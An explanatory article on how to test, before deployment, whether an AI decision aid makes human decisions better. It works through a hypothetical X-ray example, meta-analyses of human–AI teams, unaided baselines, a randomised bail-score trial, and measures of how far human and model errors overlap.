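# Testing whether a model can improve human judgement before deploying it as an aid

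## What the test asks and what assistance must beat

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model offers advice on a case and a person makes the decision. The advice is usually a suggested answer, which may come with a confidence score or an explanation. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) lists clinical diagnosis, finance, the courts and forecasting among the fields where developers have built such aids. These aids could improve decisions because people and models tend to make different mistakes, so each might catch some of the other's.

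Whether that hope is reasonable depends on the task, and one can learn a good deal about it before showing anyone the model's advice. This takes cases with known answers, people's unaided decisions on those cases, and the model's answers to them. If people rarely err, or err only where the model does too, the advice has little to offer. If they err often and the model is right in many of those cases, the advice could help, provided people can tell when to follow it. The comparison requires deciding first what would count as an improvement.

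### Three conditions and two bars

The test compares the human alone, the model alone, and the human with the model. $A_H$, $A_M$ and $A_{HM}$ are the shares of cases that each gets right. *Augmentation* means that people do better with the model's help than without it, or $A_{HM} > A_H$. *Complementarity* means that people with the model's help do better than both unaided people and the model alone, or $A_{HM} > \max(A_H, A_M)$. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls complementarity "human–AI synergy", and *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) calls it "complementary team performance".

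Complementarity always implies augmentation. The reverse holds only if the human is at least as accurate as the model, because then the human's score is the one to beat under both definitions. If the model is more accurate, a person can achieve augmentation without using any judgement, by copying the model every time. This matters when reading the literature because, as Hemmer and colleagues point out, studies that show assisted people outperforming unaided people often leave out the comparison with the model alone.

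In an invented example, a doctor and a model each read the same 1,000 X-rays and answer "fracture" or "no fracture". Later examinations established the correct answer for every X-ray. The *four-cell table* counts how many X-rays both read correctly, how many only the doctor did, how many only the model did, and how many neither did.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 740 | 60 (model-only errors) |
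| **Doctor wrong** | 110 (human-only errors) | 90 (shared errors) |

The first row adds up to 800, so the doctor is 80% accurate. The first column adds up to 850, so the model is 85% accurate. The four counts also set an upper limit on the accuracy the two could reach together. In practice, the doctor's row is the hard one to fill in, because it is difficult to get a fair record of how people decide without help.

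Now the doctor reads the X-rays with the model's answer on the screen. The example assumes that the doctor keeps every answer on which the two agree, although real doctors might occasionally reverse one. With only two possible answers, they agree on the 740 cases where both are right and the 90 where both are wrong, so all the shared errors remain. The rest of the result depends on the 170 disagreements. In the 60 cases where only the model is wrong, the doctor keeps the correct answer 24 times and abandons it 36 times. In the 110 cases where only the doctor was wrong, the doctor switches to the model's correct answer 84 times and keeps the wrong one 26 times. The total is 740 + 24 + 84 = 848 correct readings, or 84.8%.

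This is augmentation without complementarity. With the model's help, the doctor corrects 84 of the errors made when working alone but makes 36 new ones, a net gain of 48 correct cases. The doctor also overrules the model 50 times, rightly in 24 cases and wrongly in 26, a net loss of 2 compared with the model alone. Chance could easily produce a gap of two cases in a real sample, but the numbers here are exact by stipulation. A trial that compared only doctors with and without the model would show a clear success, although the model alone would have done slightly better than the aided doctor.

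### Choosing the bar

Which bar applies depends on what would replace the assisted doctor. If the law requires a doctor to sign every reading, the model can't be used alone. The alternative is then the unaided doctor at 80%, and assistance that prevents 48 errors in every thousand readings looks well worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the human-alone comparison where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, or where the AI does not align with human values.

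Suppose instead that the hospital is free to let the model read X-rays by itself. The alternative to the assisted doctor is now a model that is 85% accurate and takes none of a doctor's time. The assisted doctor costs more and errs slightly more often. Steyvers and Kumar ask why a person should be involved at all, absent ethical or legal reasons, if people could have improved simply by always following the advice. If accuracy is what the hospital cares about, only complementarity justifies pairing the doctor with the model.

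Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the Vaccaro paper includes an anonymous referee's objection to the first version. The referee wrote that algorithms may already beat people on average at bail predictions or radiology, but institutions still insist on human involvement because they worry about edge cases. In software, even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a system. Average performance does not measure a person's value in guarding against such errors.

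*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) takes up the point in its revised preprint and suggests composite measures that weight each kind of error by its expected cost. It adds that the human-alone comparison also suits high-stakes settings of this kind. The first suggestion seems stronger than the second. Suppose the doctor's 24 correct overrulings mostly caught fractures that the model had missed, while the 26 mistaken ones mostly raised false alarms. A hospital that fears missed fractures could then reasonably prefer the assisted doctor to the model, despite the lower accuracy. But its reason would be that the pair beats the model on a cost-weighted score, which is still complementarity, judged by a different measure. High stakes change which measure to use, but they do not by themselves justify dropping the comparison with the model alone.

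### What 106 experiments found

The test is needed before deployment because assisted people do not routinely outperform the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The best-known evidence that they do not is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which statistically pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments. They searched three research databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and 74 of the 5,126 papers they found met their criteria. To qualify, a study had to measure the performance of the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in the X-ray example.

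For each experiment, the meta-analysis compared the human–AI combination with the human or the AI alone, whichever had done better on average. The combination did worse, by a margin that is conventionally considered small (Hedges' *g* of −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples. Dividing by the spread makes it possible to pool studies that measure accuracy with studies that measure error or quality. In a study whose scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 would mean that the combination scored 2.3 points below the better of the two alone.

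Compared with humans alone, humans with AI did better on average. The effect was *g* = +0.64, a medium to large gain, or 6.4 points on the same imaginary scale. The average experiment therefore resembles the X-ray example, with augmentation but no complementarity. The positive figure deserves a little more suspicion than the negative one, because the preprint reports signs of publication bias in the comparison with humans alone and none in the comparison with the better single source.

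The average conceals a sharp split according to who was better unaided:

| | Combination against the better single source |
|---|---|
| Human better than AI when alone | *g* = +0.46 |
| AI better than human when alone | *g* = −0.54 |

Part of this pattern arises because assisted people are compared with whichever does better alone, the person or the model. People who are better than the model can match that standard by ignoring its advice, so any good advice they take is a gain. Those who are worse than the model can match it only by giving up their own judgement, and each time they wrongly overrule the model lowers their performance. Assistance produced a large gain over humans alone where the AI was stronger (*g* = +0.74), but in those experiments the AI would, on average, have done better by itself.

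Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached 69%. In classifying images of birds, the AI again scored 73%, people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

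That is plausible, but the hotel result has another possible explanation. Telling fake reviews from real ones is a two-way choice, and 55% is not far above guessing, so people may have had little to contribute. Steyvers and Kumar distinguish these two kinds of failure. In one, the potential for complementarity never existed, because one party was much better than the other and their errors overlapped too much. In the other, it existed but people wasted it by relying on the model in the wrong places. The first calls for a better-matched model, or none, and the second for better training or a better interface. A pooled average cannot show which failure occurred, but a four-cell table for the task in question can help distinguish them, and it can be filled in before deployment.

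The average is also a poor predictor of the effect on any particular task. An estimated 97.7% of the variation among the effects reflects something other than sampling error. The kind of task accounts for some of it. Tasks in which people choose among fixed options, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows a fracture, showed a loss (*g* = −0.27). Tasks in which people create open-ended content showed a gain (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 effects, that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add to help people use advice well, made no significant difference.

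### Updates and a critique

The results also varied by year of publication. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI systems, reports that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022–23. That might have suggested that the shortfall was disappearing.

The newest evidence does not support that guess. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their earlier analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, this time covering only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They used AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the numbers, which yielded 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Humans and AI together did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second effect was also negative in 2024,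 but the studies differ and the confidence intervals overlap, so the update does not show that the shortfall has grown.

The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because the researchers did not require studies to test the AI alone this time. For the rest, it is unknown whether the person improved on the AI. Removing outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall to −0.20. The outcomes also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality. The automated pipeline may have made mistakes too. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage by hand, which they describe as a sanity check. A second AI agent, built on a different family of models, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions it sampled and 83% of the decisions made on full texts.

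A different challenge concerns how much the original experiments let people learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 studies. The typical study gave participants a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions with such feedback. Under the typical conditions, people have little chance to find out where the AI is weak, and a doctor who works with the same model for a year might do better.

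Their reanalysis suggests this but doesn't establish it. Effects averaged +0.12 against the better single source in conditions with feedback and −0.17 in conditions without it, but neither figure was credibly different from zero. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. The +0.30 comes from 24 effects, and its credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues call their results correlational and ask for experiments that do. They also note that people learn little from late or noisy feedback, which limits what one can expect in jobs where the truth emerges slowly or never. Their critique weakens any inference from the 2024 average to experienced users. The case for examining each task separately still holds, and is arguably stronger, because the same model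 could fail with newcomers and succeed with people who are familiar with how it behaves.

### The size and the cost of a gain

Some philosophers of science object to complementarity itself as a standard. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) starts from the usual formal definition. Let $L_H$, $L_{AI}$ and $L_{HAI}$ be the error of the human, the AI and the pair on some set of cases. Complementarity is 1 if $L_{HAI} < \min(L_H, L_{AI})$ and 0 otherwise. This yes-or-no measure leaves out the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it.

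In the X-ray example, the total of 848 correct readings is below the model's 850, so the verdict is no. If the doctor had handled three more disagreements correctly, the total would be 851 and the verdict would be yes, as it would be at 900. The standard is also purely relative, as Ferrario and colleagues observe, so an unskilled person and a poor model can meet it by making fewer errors together than either makes alone, even if they still make many. A good overall result can also hide worse results for some group of patients. Nobody can meet the standard with a model that never errs, although a person who defers to it would be part of a very reliable process.

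They propose treating complementarity as one piece of evidence among several that a way of working is reliable, rather than as the goal. Other evidence includes whether performance holds up when the model changes, whether the task measures the right thing, and whether the institution trains its staff and monitors errors. They offer a checklist for reporting this evidence and advise regulators against making complementarity a compliance target.

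The other part is arithmetic. They define the gross gain as the error of the better single source minus the error of the pair, $\Delta = \min(L_H, L_{AI}) - L_{HAI}$. From this they subtract the cost $c$ of working together, in minutes or money, multiplied by a conversion rate $\lambda$:

$$\Delta^{\text{net}} = \Delta - \lambda c$$

The rate $\lambda$ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the institution would accept. Suppose the doctor who reaches 851 spends one minute on each X-ray, 1,000 minutes in all, and the hospital wants at least one error avoided for every 100 minutes. The hospital needs ten avoided errors but gets one, so the net gain over the model is −9 avoided errors per thousand readings. The pair has complementarity, but the hospital should still use the model alone if it is free to do so. The paper gives a similar example, in which a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition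 tool usually agree and their joint work is slightly better than either alone, but every extra round of checking takes scarce expert time and delays a court.

Much of the objection is fair, but it has limited force against the existing evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled effect sizes, not verdicts, and Ferrario and colleagues themselves say that a continuous measure can replace the binary one. The omission of time is more serious, since an average *g* for accuracy doesn't measure how long people took. The proposed formula makes that omission visible, but someone still has to do the hard part of setting $\lambda$, and two hospitals with identical results could reach opposite conclusions. The formula also uses the better single source as its only baseline. Where a doctor has to decide anyway, the same subtraction can be done with the doctor alone as the baseline. If consulting the model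 adds a minute to each reading, the original 848 correct readings represent 48 errors avoided. Subtracting the ten that the hospital demands for the added time leaves a net gain of 38.

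## Measuring how often and where unaided people err

The doctor in the X-ray example misreads 200 X-rays in 1,000. This 20% error rate could arise because every doctor has a one-in-five chance of misreading any X-ray, through haste or a lapse of attention. Or 200 of the X-rays may be so deceptive that every doctor misreads them, while no doctor misreads the other 800. One reading of each X-ray can't distinguish these explanations, because it shows only whether one doctor got that X-ray right. The *unaided baseline*, meaning the errors people make without the model's help, therefore has to be recorded case by case, with several people judging each case.

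### An error rate for each case

Let $p_i$ be the share of doctors who would misread X-ray $i$. The average of the $p_i$ is the mean error rate $\bar p$, here 0.2. Their spread shows whether doctors tend to fail on the same X-rays. If two doctors of similar skill read the same X-ray independently, the chance that both misread it, averaged over all X-rays, is

$$\overline{p^2} = \bar p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

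If all errors are random lapses, every $p_i$ is 0.2, the variance is zero, and two doctors misread the same X-ray 4% of the time. If all doctors misread the same 200 X-rays, that figure is 20%. Most real tasks probably fall in between. Suppose every doctor misreads the same 100 X-rays and has a one-in-nine chance of misreading each of the other 900, which again makes 200 errors per doctor. Two doctors would then both be wrong on about 111 X-rays, or 11.1%.

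When an error varies from person to person, most doctors can see the right answer in the image. A model that gets the image right can prompt a doctor who missed it to look again, and the doctor has a fair chance of recognising the mistake, but a colleague could help in the same way. When nearly everyone makes the same error, a colleague will usually repeat it, so a model that gets those X-rays right can provide answers that few doctors could. Its advice is probably harder to accept, though, because a doctor who looks again and still sees no fracture has only the model's answer to go on.

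Two readings per X-ray are enough to estimate how much doctors' errors overlap across a large set, but not to identify the difficult X-rays. Even with five doctors, there is a 33% chance that none of them will misread an X-ray that a fifth of all doctors would misread. More doctors per X-ray also usually means fewer X-rays for the same money, which makes the mean less certain. In the mixed example, the standard error of the mean is about 1.3 percentage points with one reading each of 1,000 X-rays and 2.1 points with five readings each of 200, but only the second design provides any information about where doctors fail.

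Research on human ratings of AI output suggests that the best number of people per case can be large. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used seven real datasets to simulate comparisons between two AI models. For a fixed total number of ratings, fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could give more reproducible results than more items with fewer ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number also depends on whether the analysis tracks each rater across items. Tracking raters raised it from 40 to 100 in one dataset. These figures don't transfer directly to X-rays, because they come from comparisons between AI models and having 100 radiologists read each image is impractical. But they suggest that the usual handful of readers is a compromise to limit cost.

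### Who the people are and how they work

Human error is well measured in face matching, where a person decides whether two photographs, or a photograph and a live face, show the same individual. Researchers know the correct answer for each pair when they build a test. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* reports routine error rates of 10% to 20%, even with high-quality frontal photographs taken on the same day. Accuracy falls further when the photographs are taken months apart or are of poor quality, according to *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*.

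Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, cite the same 10% to 20% range and note that it includes people who match faces for a living. One of their two sources is *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), in which passport officers compared photographs with the live bearers of ID cards and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs. An openly available model that Kokje and colleagues used was right on 92.9% of their face pairs, so a model could plausibly help with this task.

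In the passport study, officers were no more accurate than students, and on a standard test they did no better than the general population. Some officers did very well, but length of experience and training did not explain which ones. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports a similar result for officers who check lists of possible matches produced by software. These officers check an average of 60 lists a day, yet they did no better than untrained students, who made errors on more than half of the lists they were tested on. For face matching, a sample of students may therefore give a good estimate of professionals' average performance. But individuals differ so much that a baseline from two or three officers could be far from that average, so the record should show who gave each answer.

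This may not hold in other fields. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a scoping review, reports that expert physicians diagnose more accurately and faster than novices. Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, criticise experiments that give untrained crowdworkers tasks that require extensive expertise, since there is no reason to expect novices to contribute what the model lacks. In a pre-deployment test, a novice baseline also exaggerates how much the model could improve the judgement of the people who do the job.

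Evaluations with other purposes choose different participants. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample suits a comparison between AI and people in general, but it would be a poor baseline for reading X-rays. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, instead recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

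Using the best attempt as the baseline makes it hard to beat. If two experts each succeed 80% of the time, independently, at least one of them succeeds 96% of the time. This baseline is reasonable for testing whether AI can outdo experts, but it would understate how much help one expert could use, because nobody knows in advance which expert will do best on a given task. *TasteVal* also shows that "unaided" now needs a definition. All its experts worked with an AI system that wrote code for them, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Where people already use AI for part of their work, the baseline should remove only the help being tested.

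The test conditions matter as much as the people tested. A baseline can be a poor guide to what advice will do if people get the same instructions and tools as the AI, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends. Doctors may see the patient in person, as Rastogi and colleagues point out, and radiologists may know the patient's history. An experiment that withholds such information measures doctors at a disadvantage they don't have at work. Kokje and colleagues cropped clothing and background out of their photographs, which isolates the ability to match faces but removes things a border officer would see. Time limits can distort the baseline in either direction, depending on whether people have more or less time at work.

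Motivation is harder to reproduce. Participants in Kokje and colleagues' first experiment did the task online for course credit. The researchers excluded five of the 99 for scoring below chance, answering in under a second on average, or both. This was a sensible precaution against people who weren't trying, but any such rule raises baseline accuracy, and tired professionals have lapses too. Real consequences may change which errors people make as well as how many. For example, a doctor who could face a lawsuit over a missed fracture may report more doubtful ones.

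Anyone using a published baseline needs to know how its producers made these choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, and how they were recruited. Developers must also describe any differences between the human test and the model's or, if there was no human baseline, explain why one was inappropriate or infeasible. For the test described here, the report would also include each person's answer to each case.

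### One reader or three

A hospital that wants fewer errors could buy a model, but it could also ask more doctors. Suppose three doctors, each 80% accurate, read every X-ray independently and the hospital adopts the majority answer. That answer is correct when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

The model's 85% accuracy is higher than one doctor's 80% but lower than the 89.6% that three doctors reach by majority vote. The 89.6% assumes that the doctors err independently. If they tend to misread the same X-rays, the majority is wrong more often. For an X-ray that a share $p_i$ of doctors misread, a majority of three errs with probability $3p_i^2 - 2p_i^3$. Even when every doctor is 80% accurate, the average of this probability over all 1,000 X-rays varies widely with how much their errors overlap. Each row below gives the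 number of X-rays that every doctor misreads, and the remaining errors fall at random on the other X-rays.

| X-rays that every doctor misreads | Two doctors both wrong | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 89.6% |
| 100 | 11.1% | 86.9% |
| 150 | 15.3% | 84.2% |
| 200 | 20.0% | 80.0% |

With 150 such X-rays, the model beats the three doctors. Measuring the second column takes only two doctors per X-ray, so even a small baseline study can indicate whether a group would be a serious rival to the model.

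In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) pooled diagnoses that physicians had given independently for structured cases online. Groups of two outperformed individuals, and accuracy continued to increase up to groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists also beat individual specialists on cases from the specialists' own field. Pooling could not have improved accuracy if the physicians had all made the same mistakes. However, the cases were written exercises and the pooling used weighted lists of possible diagnoses, so the size of the gain may differ for a vote on an image.

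*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* shows, in a setting closer to the example, that pooling independent readings of spinal X-rays and MRI scans improved both the detection of disease and the recognition of healthy spines. The groups outperformed their average member, but they outperformed their best member only if the members were similarly skilled. If three independent readers are 90%, 70% and 70% accurate, for instance, their majority is right 86.8% of the time. That is well above their average of 76.7% but below the best reader's 90%, so the hospital would do better to ask that reader alone, if it knew who that was.

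If two doctors already read each of the hospital's X-rays, comparing the model with one doctor exaggerates the model's value. If the hospital can afford only one, a majority vote of three doctors is mainly of theoretical interest, since it takes three times as much of the doctors' time. The conversion rate between errors and costs that Ferrario and colleagues proposed applies to extra doctors as well as to a model.

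### Where the right answer comes from

All these calculations assume that someone knows the correct answers. In the example, later examinations established them. Where no such examination exists, researchers often ask a panel of experts and treat its verdict as the truth. This works badly if the panel includes the people under test. Suppose three doctors err independently, each is 80% accurate, and their majority verdict counts as the right answer. Each doctor will agree with the majority 84% of the time, and so will appear more accurate than they are. The distortion grows as the doctors share more errors, until doctors who always make the same mistakes all appear perfect.

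A separate panel removes this circularity but may still make mistakes that are common in the profession. Suppose a panel makes the same mistake as the doctor on 40 of the 110 X-rays that the doctor misread and the model read correctly, and is right about all the other X-rays. Because there are only two possible answers, those 40 human-only errors are recorded as model-only errors. The doctor's measured accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, and the model's falls from 85% to 81%. The model now appears less accurate than the doctor, and 40 cases in which it could have helped look like cases in which it would have misled the doctor. A model may help most where nearly every doctor errs, so it is worth paying for evidence that doesn't depend on the same judgement, such as findings from surgery or a later scan.

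Cases that divide the panel are likely to include the ones people find hard, so dropping them lowers the measured error rate. Treating a three-to-two vote as certain truth isn't much better, because some of the answers counted as errors will be defensible readings. Reporting the results with and without the disputed cases at least shows how much the error rate depends on them.

A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Rastogi and colleagues discuss a hospital tool that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their need for care. The two differed systematically, and the tool contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white patients. A doctor who correctly recognised that a patient needed more care than their past costs suggested would have scored worse on a test that treated costs as the correct answers.

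### Outcomes that past decisions hide

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. A judge who keeps someone in jail does not find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because past decisions select which cases have an observable outcome. Measuring judges' errors only on those cases would count the dangerous people they released but miss the harmless people they detained.

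A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided part of this problem. Shortly after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court, known as a signature bond, or require cash bail. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses criminal history and age to score the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

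*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge received the scores and recommendation only if the number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added information about the person's family, work or record. The judges therefore worked under their normal conditions, with information that the formula did not use. The trial assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the first analysis covered 1,891 first arrests from the initial 12 months. It found that providing the scores and recommendation had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards.

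Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked out how to test the separate question of whether the scores made judges more accurate. They call cash bail correct if the person would have committed a new crime on a signature bond, and a signature bond correct if the person would not have. A judge's error is visible when someone who was released commits a new crime, but not when the judge imposes cash bail on someone who would not have committed one.

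Randomisation makes it possible to compare even the invisible errors. The two halves of the trial should contain the same proportion of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of them receives either a signature bond, in which case their good behaviour is visible, or cash bail. If judges with scores give signature bonds to one percentage point more of these people, they must be imposing needless cash bail on one point fewer. The change in the error rate is then

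$$\Delta = (FN_1 - FN_0) - (TN_1 - TN_0)$$

$FN$ is the share of all cases in which someone released on a signature bond commits a new crime, and $TN$ is the share in which someone released does not. The subscripts 1 and 0 mark decisions with and without the scores. The method assumes that the scores affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

The counts that Imai and colleagues report for new criminal activity allow a rough calculation:

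| | Without scores (943 cases) | With scores (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |

With the scores, judges' rate of visible errors was 1.07 points lower and, by the argument above, their rate of invisible errors was 0.67 points lower. The total fall of 1.74 points has a 95% margin of about 7 points in either direction, so chance could easily explain it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement, using slightly updated data and adjusting for differences between cases. This is weak evidence for the scores, but the margin is so wide that a gain of several points can't be ruled out from the interim data alone.

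The table also shows that the trial cannot establish how often unaided judges are wrong. Their detectable errors make up 22% of cases. Anywhere from none to all of their cash-bail decisions could also be errors that the trial cannot detect, so the total lies between 22% and 48%. The trial also doesn't provide error rates for individual cases, because each case received only one decision. Researchers could show the same file to several judges, but that would measure how much the judges disagree and would not supply the missing outcomes.

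No one in the trial had their bail set by formula, so the score alone can only be compared with judges within a range. That range was narrow enough to show that always following the recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail. The paper's preprint, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), reports that judges who didn't see the recommendation chose a signature bond in 195 cases where the formula favoured cash bail, and cash bail in only 89 where it favoured a signature bond. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but their decisions were not detectably more accurate.

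Even in a randomised trial, the unaided baseline can be biased. The same judges decided cases with and without the scores, and a judge who has read hundreds of scores may start to weigh cases as the formula does even when no score is provided. The formula would then influence some of the supposedly unaided decisions, and its measured effect would be too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how the assignment of cases to judges can bias such estimates. Assigning some judges to work entirely without the model would reduce this bias, but the trial would then need enough judges to average out the differences between them.

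Griffin, Danser and colleagues released the final results in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The scores shifted decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the scores were available and 58% when they were not. But the researchers found no significant change in new crimes (28% of cases with scores and 27% without), missed court dates or days in jail. Their best guess is that the scores separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly and that bail deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

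If that estimate is right, the definition of error has a weakness, because it counts cash bail as correct for someone who would commit a crime regardless, even though the bail prevents nothing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose judging each decision by what would happen under both options, so that preventing a crime counts differently from merely predicting one. They applied this to 9,855 cases from a similar trial in Utah. Judges there were harsher than the formula, imposing cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of cases without the scores and 46.1% with them. Whether the scores improved decisions depended on how the researchers valued the outcomes. The more harm they attributed to cash bail itself, the stronger the case for giving judges the scores.

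## Measuring how far human and model errors overlap

After recording people's unaided decisions on each case, evaluators can compare them with the model's answers to the same cases. In the X-ray example, the doctor misreads 200 X-rays and the model misreads 150, including 90 that the doctor also misreads. Whether 90 is a large overlap depends on how often each errs and on what the evaluators want to know.

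### Overlap beyond chance

The model misreads 15% of all X-rays. If its errors were unrelated to the doctor's, it would also misread 15% of the 200 X-rays the doctor misread, which is 30, or 3% of the total. The doctor and the model actually both misread 90, or 9% of the total, three times as many as expected by chance.

The raw count of shared errors misleads unless it is compared with the count expected from unrelated errors, because it grows with the error rates. A doctor and a model that were each 60% accurate, with unrelated errors, would both be wrong on 16% of cases. The rate of agreement also misleads, because it is high whenever both are highly accurate. In the X-ray example, the doctor and the model are both right or both wrong on 83% of cases, but two readers with unrelated errors would agree in this way on 90.5% if each were 95% accurate.

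*Error correlation* puts the excess over chance on a scale from −1 to 1. Let $e_H$ and $e_M$ be the error rates of the human and the model, and $e_{HM}$ the share of cases that both get wrong. The usual measure is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two lists of rights and wrongs:

$$\phi = \frac{e_{HM} - e_H e_M}{\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_M(1-e_M)}} = \frac{0.09 - 0.03}{\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.15 \times 0.85}} \approx 0.42$$

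Suppose the hospital is also considering a weaker model that misreads 300 X-rays and shares 90 of those errors with the doctor. The raw overlap is the same as before, but chance alone would now produce 60 shared errors, and phi is only 0.16.

Much of the research on people and models uses a close relative of phi, Cohen's kappa. Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 to measure agreement between raters. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to whether each answer was right or wrong and called the result *error consistency*. It compares the observed agreement, 83% in the example, with the agreement expected by chance, which is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71%:

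$$\kappa = \frac{0.83 - 0.71}{1 - 0.71} \approx 0.41$$

Phi and kappa are equal when the human and the model are equally accurate, and they stay close when the accuracies are similar. When the accuracies differ a lot, neither can come near 1. Suppose a much better model misreads only 20 X-rays, and the doctor misreads all 20 as well. Their errors overlap as much as they can, but phi is 0.29 and kappa is 0.15. The doctor could not correct this model on any X-ray, but someone who saw only the kappa might conclude that the two make largely unrelated mistakes and would be good at catching each other's.

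### Accuracy when the model is wrong

A more direct measure is how often the unaided doctor is right on the cases that the model gets wrong. The original model misreads 150 X-rays, and the doctor reads 60 of them (40%) correctly. On the 850 X-rays that the model reads correctly, the doctor is right 740 times (87%). With the better model, the doctor's accuracy when the model is wrong is zero, which was not apparent from kappa.

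| Measure | X-ray example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors (expected by chance) | 9% (3%) | On how many cases does neither have the right answer? |
| Error correlation (phi) | 0.42 | How strongly do the errors go together, given how often each errs? |
| Error consistency (kappa) | 0.41 | How far does agreement in being right or wrong exceed chance? |
| Human accuracy when the model is wrong | 40% | How often does the person have an answer that the model lacks? |
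| Human accuracy when the model is right | 87% | How often does the person already have the model's correct answer? |

The last two figures need to be read together. A coin toss between "fracture" and "no fracture" would be right on half of the X-rays that the model misreads, compared with 40% for the doctor, but it would also be right on only half of the X-rays that the model reads correctly, so the toss gives no information about when to doubt the model. The doctor's 40% also applies to decisions made without seeing the model's answer. A doctor who can see it may give up their own correct answer, as happened in 36 of the 60 cases described earlier.

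To see how much the advice could help the doctor, one can measure how often the model is right when the doctor is wrong. The model correctly reads 110 of the 200 cases the doctor misreads, or 55%. Phi and kappa each combine both directions into a single number, so they can't show how this rate differs from the rate at which the doctor is right when the model is wrong.

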